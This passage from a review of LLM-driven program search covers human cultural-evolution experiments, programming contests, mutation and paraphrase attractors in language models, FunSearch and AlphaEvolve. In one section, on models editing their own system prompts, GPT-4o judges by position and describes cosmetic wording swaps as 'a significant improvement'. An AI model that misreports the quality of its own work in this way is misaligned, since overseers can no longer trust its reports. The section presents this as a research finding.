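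Separated pairs did not always take different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path. Chance alone could explain this, because if each pair is equally likely to choose A or B, all three choose the same one with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 1/4$, or three groups in twelve. In the other two failed groups, the pairs started on different paths, but after contact they all moved to the more rewarding one before the group had both A3 and B3.

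The partly connected groups scored lower in the first half of the experiment, however, and the benefit of isolation depends on the task. Derex and Boyd contrast their result with an experiment by Mason and Watts, in which participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot and better connected groups did better. Any player could jump to any point on the map, so a group stuck on a minor peak could still find a higher one in a single move. Separation helps when the best design needs parts that take many steps to develop and that a single group would not develop together.

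### The pull of familiar designs

A population can also miss the best design when that design is easy to reach but looks unnatural to the people searching. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) gave 1,250 participants a virtual arrowhead and let them adjust only its width and length. Scores rose smoothly to a single peak of 1,000, so any small step in the right direction raised the score. Participants worked in chains of ten. Each saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations and submitted a final design.

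To find out which arrowheads people find natural, Thompson and Griffiths had 250 participants only rebuild what they saw, without scores. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of this kind drift towards the learners' prior, so the average arrowhead is an estimate of that prior. The other 1,000 participants worked in one of four environments that differed only in which arrowhead scored highest. Average scores were lower the further this best arrowhead was from the natural one, falling from 950 in the closest environment to 934, 883 and 856 in the most distant. The last two did not differ significantly.

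A simple model explains why the chains stopped short. Let $\theta_t$ be the width or length in generation $t$, $\theta^*$ its best value and $\mu$ the value people expect. Testing moves the design a fraction $g$ of the way towards the best value, and imperfect memory moves it a fraction $\lambda$ towards the expected one. Leaving out random noise,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g\,(\theta^* - \theta_t) + \lambda\,(\mu - \theta_t).$$

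The design settles where the two movements cancel out:

$$\theta_\infty = \mu + \frac{g}{g+\lambda}\,(\theta^* - \mu).$$

The participants' designs settled about a third of the way from the natural arrowhead to the best one. In the model, this means expectation influenced the designs about twice as strongly as testing did. Scores stopped improving after the third generation, so longer chains would not have helped.

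The strength of the pull is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in what a learner perceives and $\delta^2$ is the spread of the prior. A blurry memory or a firm expectation makes it stronger. Simulated learners without any bias, who tried four nearby designs at random and passed on the best, found the top of the hill in all four environments. The chains of people also had no archive, so a participant who inherited a poor arrowhead could not go back to a better one from two generations earlier.

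### Programming contests with public code

From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran week-long programming contests that had most parts of a design loop. Participants wrote programs for a computational problem that nobody could solve exactly in the time available, so entries could always be improved. The organisers' computer scored each entry on the quality of its results, its speed and the simplicity of its code. It then published the score, code and author's username, and anyone could use that code in their next entry. The prizes were trivial, such as a T-shirt, and people competed mainly for reputation.

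Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries from 19 online programming contests. On average, a contest had about 120 participants and 2,400 entries, and its best program scored 40 times better than its first. Progress came in bursts separated by periods of stasis, and only about 6% of entries beat the leader at the time.

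Participants copied heavily, mostly from the current leader. Miu and colleagues found that half of all entries had more than 90% of their lines in common with the leader, and fewer than 4% consisted mostly of new lines. Improvements were either small "tweaks" to the leading program or "leaps" to a program that bore little resemblance to it.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all entries | 67–75% | 25–33% |
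| Share of entries that took the lead | 94% | 6% |
| Average gain when an entry took the lead | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

The shares come from the ratios of tweaks to leaps that Miu and colleagues report, which are between 2:1 and 3:1 for all entries and 16:1 for entries that took the lead. The gains are scaled so that different contests can be compared. Roughly 8% of tweaks took the lead, compared with a little over 1% of leaps. Failed leaps also tended to score much worse than failed tweaks.

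Leaps succeeded less often than tweaks, but a successful leap gained 11 times as much as a successful tweak, so leaps account for about 40% of the total improvement. Multiplying the chance of success by the gain gives an average return per attempt 1.4 to 2.1 times as high for leaps as for tweaks. This estimate is rough because the gains vary enormously, and it may overstate the return on leaps if more of them came early in a contest, when the leader was easier to beat. It also excludes the hours it takes to write a new program. Those hours, and the risk that they would produce no improvement, explain why most participants sensibly chose to tweak.

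The contests became less diverse as they went on. Miu and colleagues counted the distinct lines of code in each 1% of a contest's entries, and their statistical model implies that this number fell by about 14% with every tenth of the contest. By the end it was roughly a quarter of its initial value. Lines of code are a crude measure of ideas, because renaming a variable creates a new line and two programs can share a principle without sharing any code. But maps of the similarity between entries show the same pattern on a larger scale. In a 2007 contest about peg solitaire, contestants collectively worked through three families of programs, one after another. In a 2009 contest, they returned to a family they had abandoned earlier, which was possible because the old code was still public.

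Miu and colleagues suspect that this convergence was sometimes premature. A new approach usually starts out worse than a leading one that dozens of people have already refined, and participants tended to neglect approaches that did not take the lead at once. This neglect could plausibly have held back results, but scores kept improving as diversity collapsed, and without a known best solution to compare with, it is unclear how much better the contests could have gone.

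From 2004 on, the organisers tried to protect early variety by hiding all entries from other participants for the first two days, which encouraged people to explore on their own. The remedy experiment separated its pairs for much the same reason. Miu and colleagues analysed only the later days of these contests, when all entries were public, so their results do not show whether the isolation worked.

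People kept combining ideas even as diversity fell. Ninety percent of entries drew directly on five or fewer recent entries, but those had borrowed from others. Miu and colleagues traced each line of code back to the entry that introduced it and found an average of 49 original sources per entry. The average was 64 for successful tweaks and 36 for successful leaps. However, leaps took code directly from a slightly larger number of recent entries than tweaks did, which suggests that participants who made leaps often put old code to new use instead of starting from nothing.

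A later analysis, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), examined which participants took the lead. Those who always stayed close to the leader and those who always went their own way rarely did. The most successful participants stayed fairly close on average but varied a lot from one entry to the next. Part of this pattern may reflect effort, because participants who took the lead at some point submitted ten times as many entries as the rest. More entries mean both a wider range and more chances to take the lead, and the statistical model does not control for the number of entries.

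### What exact and cheap copying should change

The learning costs in Mesoudi's model arise even when people have complete instructions. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), 570 participants invented virtual tools, each of which required earlier ones. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes per person, and others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions. Both groups started each session with a list of recipes but had to rebuild the tools themselves. By the last session, rebuilding took 3.2 minutes for people working alone and 8.7 minutes for members of a chain, and the people working alone finished well ahead. They also remembered which combinations had failed, whereas the chains passed on only successes.

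A design loop avoids most of these problems. A child program starts from a working parent, and the archive can store failures as well as successes. Because copying is exact, long lineages should keep accumulating improvements, whereas chains of people spend more and more time catching up on earlier work. Exact copying should also remove the handicap of the students with four paper planes, as long as the loop selects parents by score and shows the model only a few of them. The handicap might return if the prompt includes many mediocre programs.

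In Thompson and Griffiths's model, exact copying means $\sigma^2 = 0$, so $\lambda$ is zero and the design reaches the top of a smooth hill whatever the learner's biases. But on a task with several separate hills, a language model's biases may still determine which one the loop climbs.

The risk of settling too early, however, should be greater in design loops. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups got stuck in a game where copying was easy and every score was accurate, and most design loops share these conditions. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may be best for skills that are hard to learn, and sparse ones for skills that are easy to learn and evaluate. By that reasoning, design loops are among the best candidates for splitting into separate islands, at least on tasks that reward combining different lines of work.

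Islands need different starting directions, and a single language model may not produce them. If a model picks path A over path B 90% of the time, three islands all take the same path with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$, compared with 0.25 if it picked both paths equally often. With ten islands, the probability is still 0.35. A contest with 120 programmers of different backgrounds probably had more independent starting points than a loop with ten islands and one model.

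Leaps should be more worthwhile for a loop than they were for the contestants, because a language model can write a new program in minutes, and a failure uses up some tokens and an evaluation instead of a programmer's evening. If leaps gained at least as much per attempt as tweaks did in the contests, a loop that only tweaks its leading program is probably wasting part of its budget. But to benefit from leaps, the loop must keep a promising new program long enough to refine it, even while that program scores below the leading one.

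## Repeated rewriting without selection

In a design loop, the model's preferences and the evaluator's scores both influence the result, so a search that settles on one structure may have found a good structure or only the one the model tends to write. To separate these effects, researchers have had models repeatedly rewrite texts and programs with no outside score, so that the mutation operator alone determines how each chain of rewrites develops.

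### Measuring attractors with a telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) borrows its method from experiments in which people pass a story along a chain. A language model received a text written by a person and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh instance of the model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment covered 20 starting texts and six models. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

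To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0.$$

If the end of one chain becomes the start of the next and $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the values approach

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}.$$

The attractor lies at $I/(1-s)$, and its strength is $1-s$. For example, if reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with $I = 8$ and $s = 0.2$, the attractor lies at 10 years and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 20 years is at 12 after one chain and 10.4 after two.

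Attractors were strongest when the instruction left the most freedom. Continuing a text produced stronger attractors than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. Results after one step predicted later results poorly. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

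The method always yields a single attractor, even where there seem to be two. The positivity scores of texts by the Llama models split into two groups, and an attractor position calculated from one line may fall between them, where few texts lie. Averages can also hide variety, since two texts of equal length and difficulty may have nothing else in common. With programs, one can count exact repeats instead.

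### Three hundred mutations without a score

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, did this with a small language for steering an agent around a grid. It has 17 building blocks, and it is typed, which means that each slot in a program accepts only one kind of block. A program's skeleton keeps the control flow and replaces everything else with its category. One example program has two parts, which a block called `PROGN` runs one after the other:

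| What the part does | Code | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves forward | `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)` |
| Keeps turning right until the agent faces a resource | `WHILE(NOT(IS_RESOURCE(FORWARD)), TURN_RIGHT)` | `WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION)` |

Replacing `TURN_LEFT` with `TURN_RIGHT` creates a new program with the same skeleton, while adding another `IF` changes the skeleton. The language has four predicates, three directions and four actions, so the whole program's skeleton fits $4^2 \times 3^2 \times 4^3 = 9{,}216$ programs.

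At each step, the model received the current program, the rules of the language and an instruction to change the program, but no earlier versions. For 300 steps, every valid result replaced its parent, whatever the new program did. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, giving 150 chains. Another 150 chains used a classical mutation operator that replaces a random branch of the program (a subtree) with a randomly generated one.

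Each classical chain visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. The median language model chain visited about 10 skeletons, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. In those chains, more than 93% of the steps returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Most chains produced new programs for the first 50 to 100 steps and few after that.

Step size explains part of the gap in skeletons, because many of the instructions asked for small changes, whereas the classical operator can replace a large part of a program at once. But it does not explain why the chains kept returning to the same programs. With five of the instructions that asked for "slight", "minor" or "small" changes, the chains from the medium-sized starting program visited only 10 to 41 programs in 300 steps, although about two billion programs share that starting program's skeleton. A chain that changed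 one randomly chosen symbol at a time would reach a new program on about 97% of its steps.

Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium-sized starting program:

| Instruction | Average number of programs | Average number of skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
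| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

With the last instruction, most chains kept a single skeleton for all 300 steps, whereas with the first, the same model explored about as widely as the random operator. A design loop with a prompt like the last one could test hundreds of candidates without trying a new structure, unless the scores or the other programs in its prompt changed the model's behaviour.

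Gurkan and colleagues found the effect of wording hard to predict. For example, two instructions that both mentioned changes to the program's structure led to 28 and 124 programs from the smallest starting program. In their full results, however, only four of the 50 instructions led to more than 40 skeletons from all three starting programs, and those four all asked for exploratory, creative or structural changes.

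The choice of model also mattered. Gurkan and colleagues tested seven models with the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs and one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 225 skeletons, and in its most varied chain every step produced a new program. Reasoning also increased variety in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. However, they ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. In the first experiment, the chain that started from the medium-sized program with the "exploratory" instruction visited 86 skeletons, well below the average of 140 in the 30 later runs.

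The results come from one small language, and models may write more varied code in languages that are common in their training data. Gurkan and colleagues also never ran the programs. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, so a chain with few skeletons may still have produced many behaviours. It is also unclear whether the random operator's 143 skeletons included anything useful.

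### Why chains alternate between two versions

Gurkan and colleagues drew each chain as a graph, with a node for every program and an arrow for every mutation, to see how the chains returned to earlier programs. One representative chain spent most of its 300 steps in a two-cycle, in which program A turns into program B and B turns back into A. Self-loops, which are arrows from a node back to itself, dominated the graphs of skeletons because a mutation that only swaps symbols leaves the skeleton unchanged. Some chains remained stuck for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different program and became stuck again.

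Repeated paraphrasing has the same effect on ordinary sentences. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. In one example, the US Senate filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, each version's similarity to the one two rounds earlier averaged 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama3-70B. The cycles persisted when the researchers alternated between models, varied the prompt or raised the temperature, which makes the output more random. Their procedure kept the most probable of ten paraphrases in each round, which may have strengthened the cycles. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened them.

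A simple account can explain the cycles. Suppose a language model prefers form A to form B and B to form C, and always rewrites a text into the form it most prefers, excluding the text's current form. A chain that starts at C goes to A, then alternates between B and A. If each version must also differ from the version two steps back, the chain cycles through A, B and C in turn. Wang and colleagues observed that two-cycles became three-cycles when the prompt also included the previous paraphrase. On this account, showing a model its recent attempts and asking for something different only lengthens the cycle, unless the prompt also changes which forms the model prefers.

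### Repeated bug-fixing without tests

In ordinary code, automatic tests can show how repeated rewriting changes a program's behaviour. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs in 40 C++ programs for each of 20 contest problems. The model saw only the current version of each program and no test results. They used hidden tests to measure the probability that a rewrite makes an incorrect program correct (the repair rate) and the probability that it breaks a correct one (the damage rate).

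| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, always choosing the most probable output | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single edits, starting from correct programs | 6% | 29% |
| Single edits, starting from incorrect programs | 2% | 26% |
| Whole-file rewrites, starting from correct programs | 4% | 17% |
| Whole-file rewrites, starting from incorrect programs | 10% | 7% |

If the rates in the first row stayed constant, the long-run share of correct programs would be $0.062/(0.062 + 0.293)$, or about 17%, even though every program started out correct. Only whole-file rewriting of incorrect programs had a higher repair rate than damage rate.

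Single edits did more damage than whole-file rewrites, even though a single edit leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Preserving most of the text therefore does not guarantee that the code will still work as before. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep the logic consistent when it rewrites everything, whereas a single edit may need another edit elsewhere to compensate. However, the comparison is confounded because the prompt for single edits also included an instruction to fix only the most important bug.

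Single edits also led to more cycles and longer ones. Some chains alternated endlessly between a correct program and a broken one. A loop with tests would escape such a cycle by keeping the correct version. But tests cannot choose between versions that behave the same. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) repeatedly asked a model to make code more readable. The model restructured the code early on and later made only small edits, switching some variable names back and forth. Models also bring back deleted lines of code in searches that use scores.

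### Models that edit their own system prompts

A chain of rewrites can also end because the model decides that no further change is worthwhile. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then adopt it, reject it or declare that it was finished. Some runs asked the model to improve itself, some asked it to make itself happier, and some set no goal. Each model had nine runs, normally with a limit of 20 versions. These runs involved selection, but only by the model's own judgement of which drafts to keep.

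| Model | Runs the model ended itself | Average number of versions | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still did not stop. For most of the run the prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words long, while about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. The wording kept changing, but the structure stayed fixed. Between versions 49 and 50, for example, the prompt kept the same eight sections, while "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". GPT-4o's note described this change as a significant improvement.

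Gemini-3 Pro changed much more from one version to the next but also returned to earlier ideas. In one of the happiness runs, it adopted a persona called the Gardener, or a close variant, in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20. Each new persona began by criticizing the previous one, much like an instruction to write something different from the current version.

The Claude models usually stopped when their tests revealed no clear fault. In the runs where models were asked for improvements, Claude Opus put the same question to two versions of its prompt 13 times, while GPT-4o did so in none of its 531 test conversations. More testing did not always lead a model to stop. Grok-4 reused 37 questions from earlier rounds to check that nothing had got worse, but it never ended an improvement run. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models justified their decisions and found no mention that a better answer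 might be due to luck.

To check whether the new versions were better, Stroganov generated fresh answers under the old and new prompts and had the same model compare them blind. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Claude Opus preferred the new version in 7 of 10 comparisons and the old one in 1, though most of these wins came from its first prompt, which replaced an empty one. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3.

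In all 20 of its comparisons, GPT-4o picked the other version when the order was swapped. A judge choosing at random would agree with itself about half the time, so GPT-4o must have been choosing by position. This explains why it kept editing, because it had no sound basis for stopping if it could not tell a better version from a worse one. Its edits may still have had an effect, since a judge that chooses by position could overlook a real difference.

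A model can also stop for reasons unrelated to quality. In a small open model, Wang-Lin and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the model's judgement that code contains a bug. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing both correct and broken programs. The Claude models' early stops are therefore weak evidence that no better prompt was available, especially since Stroganov used no outside benchmark and ran each setting only three times per model. To stop at the right point, a loop needs a comparison with the previous version that is reliable enough to separate a real gain from noise.

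### Does convergence to a prior explain these results?

These chains resemble the ones in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, in which Bayesian learners drift towards the prior they share. Guo and colleagues cite a proof that the theorem also holds for language models if they learn from their prompts approximately as Bayesian learners do. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used this idea to estimate GPT-4's priors about coins, lifespans and other quantities. In the coin task, they told GPT-4 how many of ten flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. They used the predicted proportion as the coin's probability of heads, simulated ten new flips and repeated the question. Most chains ended with coins that almost always or almost never came up heads, which suggests that GPT-4's prior favours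 extremely biased coins.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model with no such expectation can produce the same result. If the model repeats the frequency it sees, three heads out of ten become a prediction of 30 out of 100. Chance then moves the count up and down until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The expected count never changes, so a chain that starts at three heads has a 30% probability of ending at ten. The result looks like the effect of a prior, but the probability of each ending depends only on the starting count.

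Cui and Yu therefore propose starting chains from different points. A chain that converges to a prior should end with the same distribution wherever it begins. On the coin task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B passed this test, but GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point, much as the simple frequency model predicts. On a question about lifespans, all the models passed, including GPT-4o-mini.

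By this test, some of the rewriting results fit a prior and others do not, or do not yet. Toxicity in the telephone game fell to nearly zero from every starting point, as a prior would predict. Positivity changed little when models rephrased text, which could mean that nothing pulled it toward a particular level or that it drifted too slowly to show within 50 steps. For program mutation, Gurkan and colleagues report how many programs each chain visited but not whether chains from different starting programs ended up at the same ones. The large effect of wording is also hard to reconcile with a single prior. If one model visits 1.7 skeletons with one instruction and 140 with another, the prior must depend on both the model and the instruction. Perez and colleagues deliberately define attractors without assuming that language models have priors.

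The two-cycles rule out the theorem's kind of learner. In a two-cycle, A and B each appear half the time, so the prior would have to give each a probability of 0.5. For Bayesian learners who sample from their posterior, the long-run probability that two successive learners both choose A is

$$\sum_d P(d)\,P(A \mid d)^2 \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_d P(d)\,P(A \mid d)\Big)^2 = P(A)^2 = 0.25,$$

because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. After choosing A, the chain must therefore choose A again at least half the time. In a two-cycle it never does. The theorem describes learners who try to reproduce what they receive, whereas paraphrasing and mutation prompts ask for something different.

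The distinction affects how to fix a stuck loop. If a chain is converging to a prior, restarting it from a new design helps only briefly, because the designs will drift back. A lasting fix has to change the prompt, the model or the selection. If the outcome depends on the starting point, islands that begin from different programs can stay different even when the same model writes all the changes.

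## Program search with an archive: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, has a score and an archive, both of which the rewriting chains lacked. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve reuse parts of its design. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested FunSearch mainly on the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest collection of $n$-digit strings, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three strings lie on a line. Three strings lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For $n = 2$, the largest collection has four of the nine possible strings, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to $n = 6$.

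In FunSearch, the model writes only the function that assigns each string a priority. The initial function gives every string the same priority. A fixed outer program builds the collection by going through the strings in order of priority and adding each one that does not complete a line.

### How FunSearch picks parents

One turn of FunSearch works as follows:

1. Pick an island at random.
2. Group the island's programs into clusters that have identical scores on every test input, and pick a cluster, favouring high scores.
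3. Pick a program from the cluster, favouring short ones. The prompt needs two programs from the island.
4. Put both programs in the prompt, the worse one first, as versions 0 and 1 of the same function. Add the empty header of version 2.
5. Have the model complete version 2, run it, and store it on the same island if it works.

Every four hours, FunSearch also deletes all programs on the half of the islands with the lowest best scores. It restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

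The clusters keep near-copies from crowding out alternatives. Suppose an island holds 99 copies of one program, plus another program with the same average score that does better on some inputs and worse on others. A random draw from all 100 programs would pick the other program 1% of the time, but FunSearch picks it half the time because it draws a cluster first.

The probability of picking cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, is

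$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of programs on the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants. The temperature $T$ falls as the island fills up and jumps back to $T_0$ after every $N$ programs. With $T_0 = 1$ and two clusters whose scores differ by 1, the better cluster has a 73% chance at the start of a cycle and a 98% chance three quarters of the way through. Each island therefore alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on its best programs. But clusters group programs by their scores and not by their ideas. If the evaluator uses only one input, two unrelated programs with the same score end up in the same cluster.

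FunSearch's islands resemble the separate pairs in Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment, except that FunSearch can never combine two lines that developed separately. The pairs succeeded because visits brought together two ingredients that different pairs had developed. In FunSearch, both programs in a prompt come from one island, and a restarted island begins with a single program. The islands work as parallel searches in which the weaker ones are eliminated, which protects against one bad start.

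### How often FunSearch succeeded

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size, so a research group would need about 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and about 100 for a 95% chance. Anyone who had looked at just one of the other 136 runs would probably have concluded that the search had reached its limit.

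Results were more reliable on the related problem of finding admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Admissible sets give a lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. All 15 runs on three versions of this problem improved the bound.

One of these versions shows that a bias can also help a search. Three of five runs found a complete set for it, and all three sets had the same kind of symmetry, although fewer than 1% of complete sets do. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this partly to FunSearch's preference for short programs and partly to the language model's tendency to write code as people do. The preferred form happened to be a good one here, whereas in Thompson and Griffiths's arrowhead experiment, people's expectations hindered them because the best design looked unnatural.

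The researchers noticed the symmetry when they read the winning program, and then restricted the search to symmetric sets. The unrestricted search had raised the growth bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had learned from the first result and narrowed the search space.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports results from removing one component of FunSearch at a time. The target was a complete symmetric set of 3,003 strings, and each version had five runs of about 2.5 million programs.

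| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, with the starting prompt used every time | 0 of 5 |
| No fixed outer program | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If the complete system and the single-island version had the same chance of success, the complete system would still get both successes 22% of the time. The average set size is more informative. Removing evolution or the outer program reduced it the most, while a single island still produced large sets. Since the version without evolution made the same number of attempts, FunSearch's advantage over it is evidence of accumulation.

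The language model also mattered. In another comparison, hand-designed rules for making random code changes replaced the model. After more than 50 million programs, these runs were still at least 240 strings short of the complete set.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve kept the basic cycle but gave the model much more to work with, as Novikov and colleagues describe:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
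|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One Python function of 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Form of the change | A new version of the function | Usually search-and-replace edits |
| Models | One small model for code | Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick ideas, Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer and better ones |
| Prompt | Two earlier programs | Earlier programs with scores and feedback, plus background such as equations or papers |
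| Evaluation of one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Attempts needed | Millions | Thousands |

The archive changed too. Novikov and colleagues say only that it combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by type and keeps the best one in each cell. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar archive in the open-source OpenEvolve. Each island has a grid whose axes are program length and how much the code differs from other code. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. A short program that scores 0.6 therefore keeps its place even if a long program scores 0.9, because they belong to different cells.

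The grid protects unusual programs better than FunSearch's clusters do, because FunSearch rarely samples from low-scoring clusters. But the grid's axes measure length and wording, so programs that use the same principle but are written differently could fill much of it.

AlphaEvolve can pass on results as well as code. For many mathematical problems, each candidate is a program that searches for a good construction, such as a packing. The program starts with the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to make large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. The final result often came from a series of different programs, so the last one might not have reached it from scratch. This is a very direct form of accumulation, in which stored constructions are copied without error.

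Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program at every step, and the system did clearly worse on both tasks at the same compute budget, averaged over three runs. On matrix multiplication, performance also fell when the researchers removed the background information, used only a small model, allowed changes to only one function, or stopped the model from improving its own instructions.

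These results support accumulation, but the comparison somewhat favors AlphaEvolve. A model given the same crude program every time may keep making small changes to it, when it could write something better from the task description alone.

### Saving one multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices if each is treated as a 2 by 2 arrangement of smaller matrices. Some methods needed fewer, but they worked only in special number systems or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and has neither limit, although it uses complex numbers. Applied repeatedly, it reduces the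 number of operations needed to multiply large $n \times n$ matrices from about $n^{2.807}$ to about $n^{2.792}$.

AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods, starting from a standard numerical optimiser. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points, then recorded the smallest number of terms and how often the program reached it. The second measure is useful because the smallest number rarely changes. A program that reaches 49 terms from 30% of its starting points is better than one that does so from 10%, even though neither sets a record.

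One evolved optimiser took 15 mutations. Among other changes, these added random noise to help exploration and a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half values, so that rounding would give an exact method. Fifteen is far more than the median of six steps that Pelleriti and colleagues found in their mathematical searches, but the number alone does not show that each change depended on the previous ones. The comparison without evolution is better evidence, although it averages over several matrix sizes and does not report the 4 by 4 case separately.

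Nobody seems to have reduced the number of multiplications further. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists a method with 47 as an unsolved problem, for complex as well as ordinary numbers. Later work has improved the method in other ways:

- Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers.
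- *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version that needs only 204 additions and other cheap operations alongside the 48 multiplications.

Progress on very large matrices has been greater. The number of operations needed to multiply two $n$ by $n$ matrices grows as $n^\omega$, and mathematicians had long conjectured that $\omega$ is 2. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) described an attempt to lower the best upper bound on $\omega$, in which each new optimiser started from its parent's best solution. OpenAI soon surpassed this work with a method that achieves $\omega = 9/4$, which Shpilka (2026) explained in October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November OpenAI argued in a preprint that 9/4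 is the exact value, but the proof is only partly machine-checked, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out a 4 by 4 method with 47 multiplications, because the limit would allow as few as 23 ($4^{9/4} \approx 22.6$).

### How ShinkaEvolve spreads its attempts

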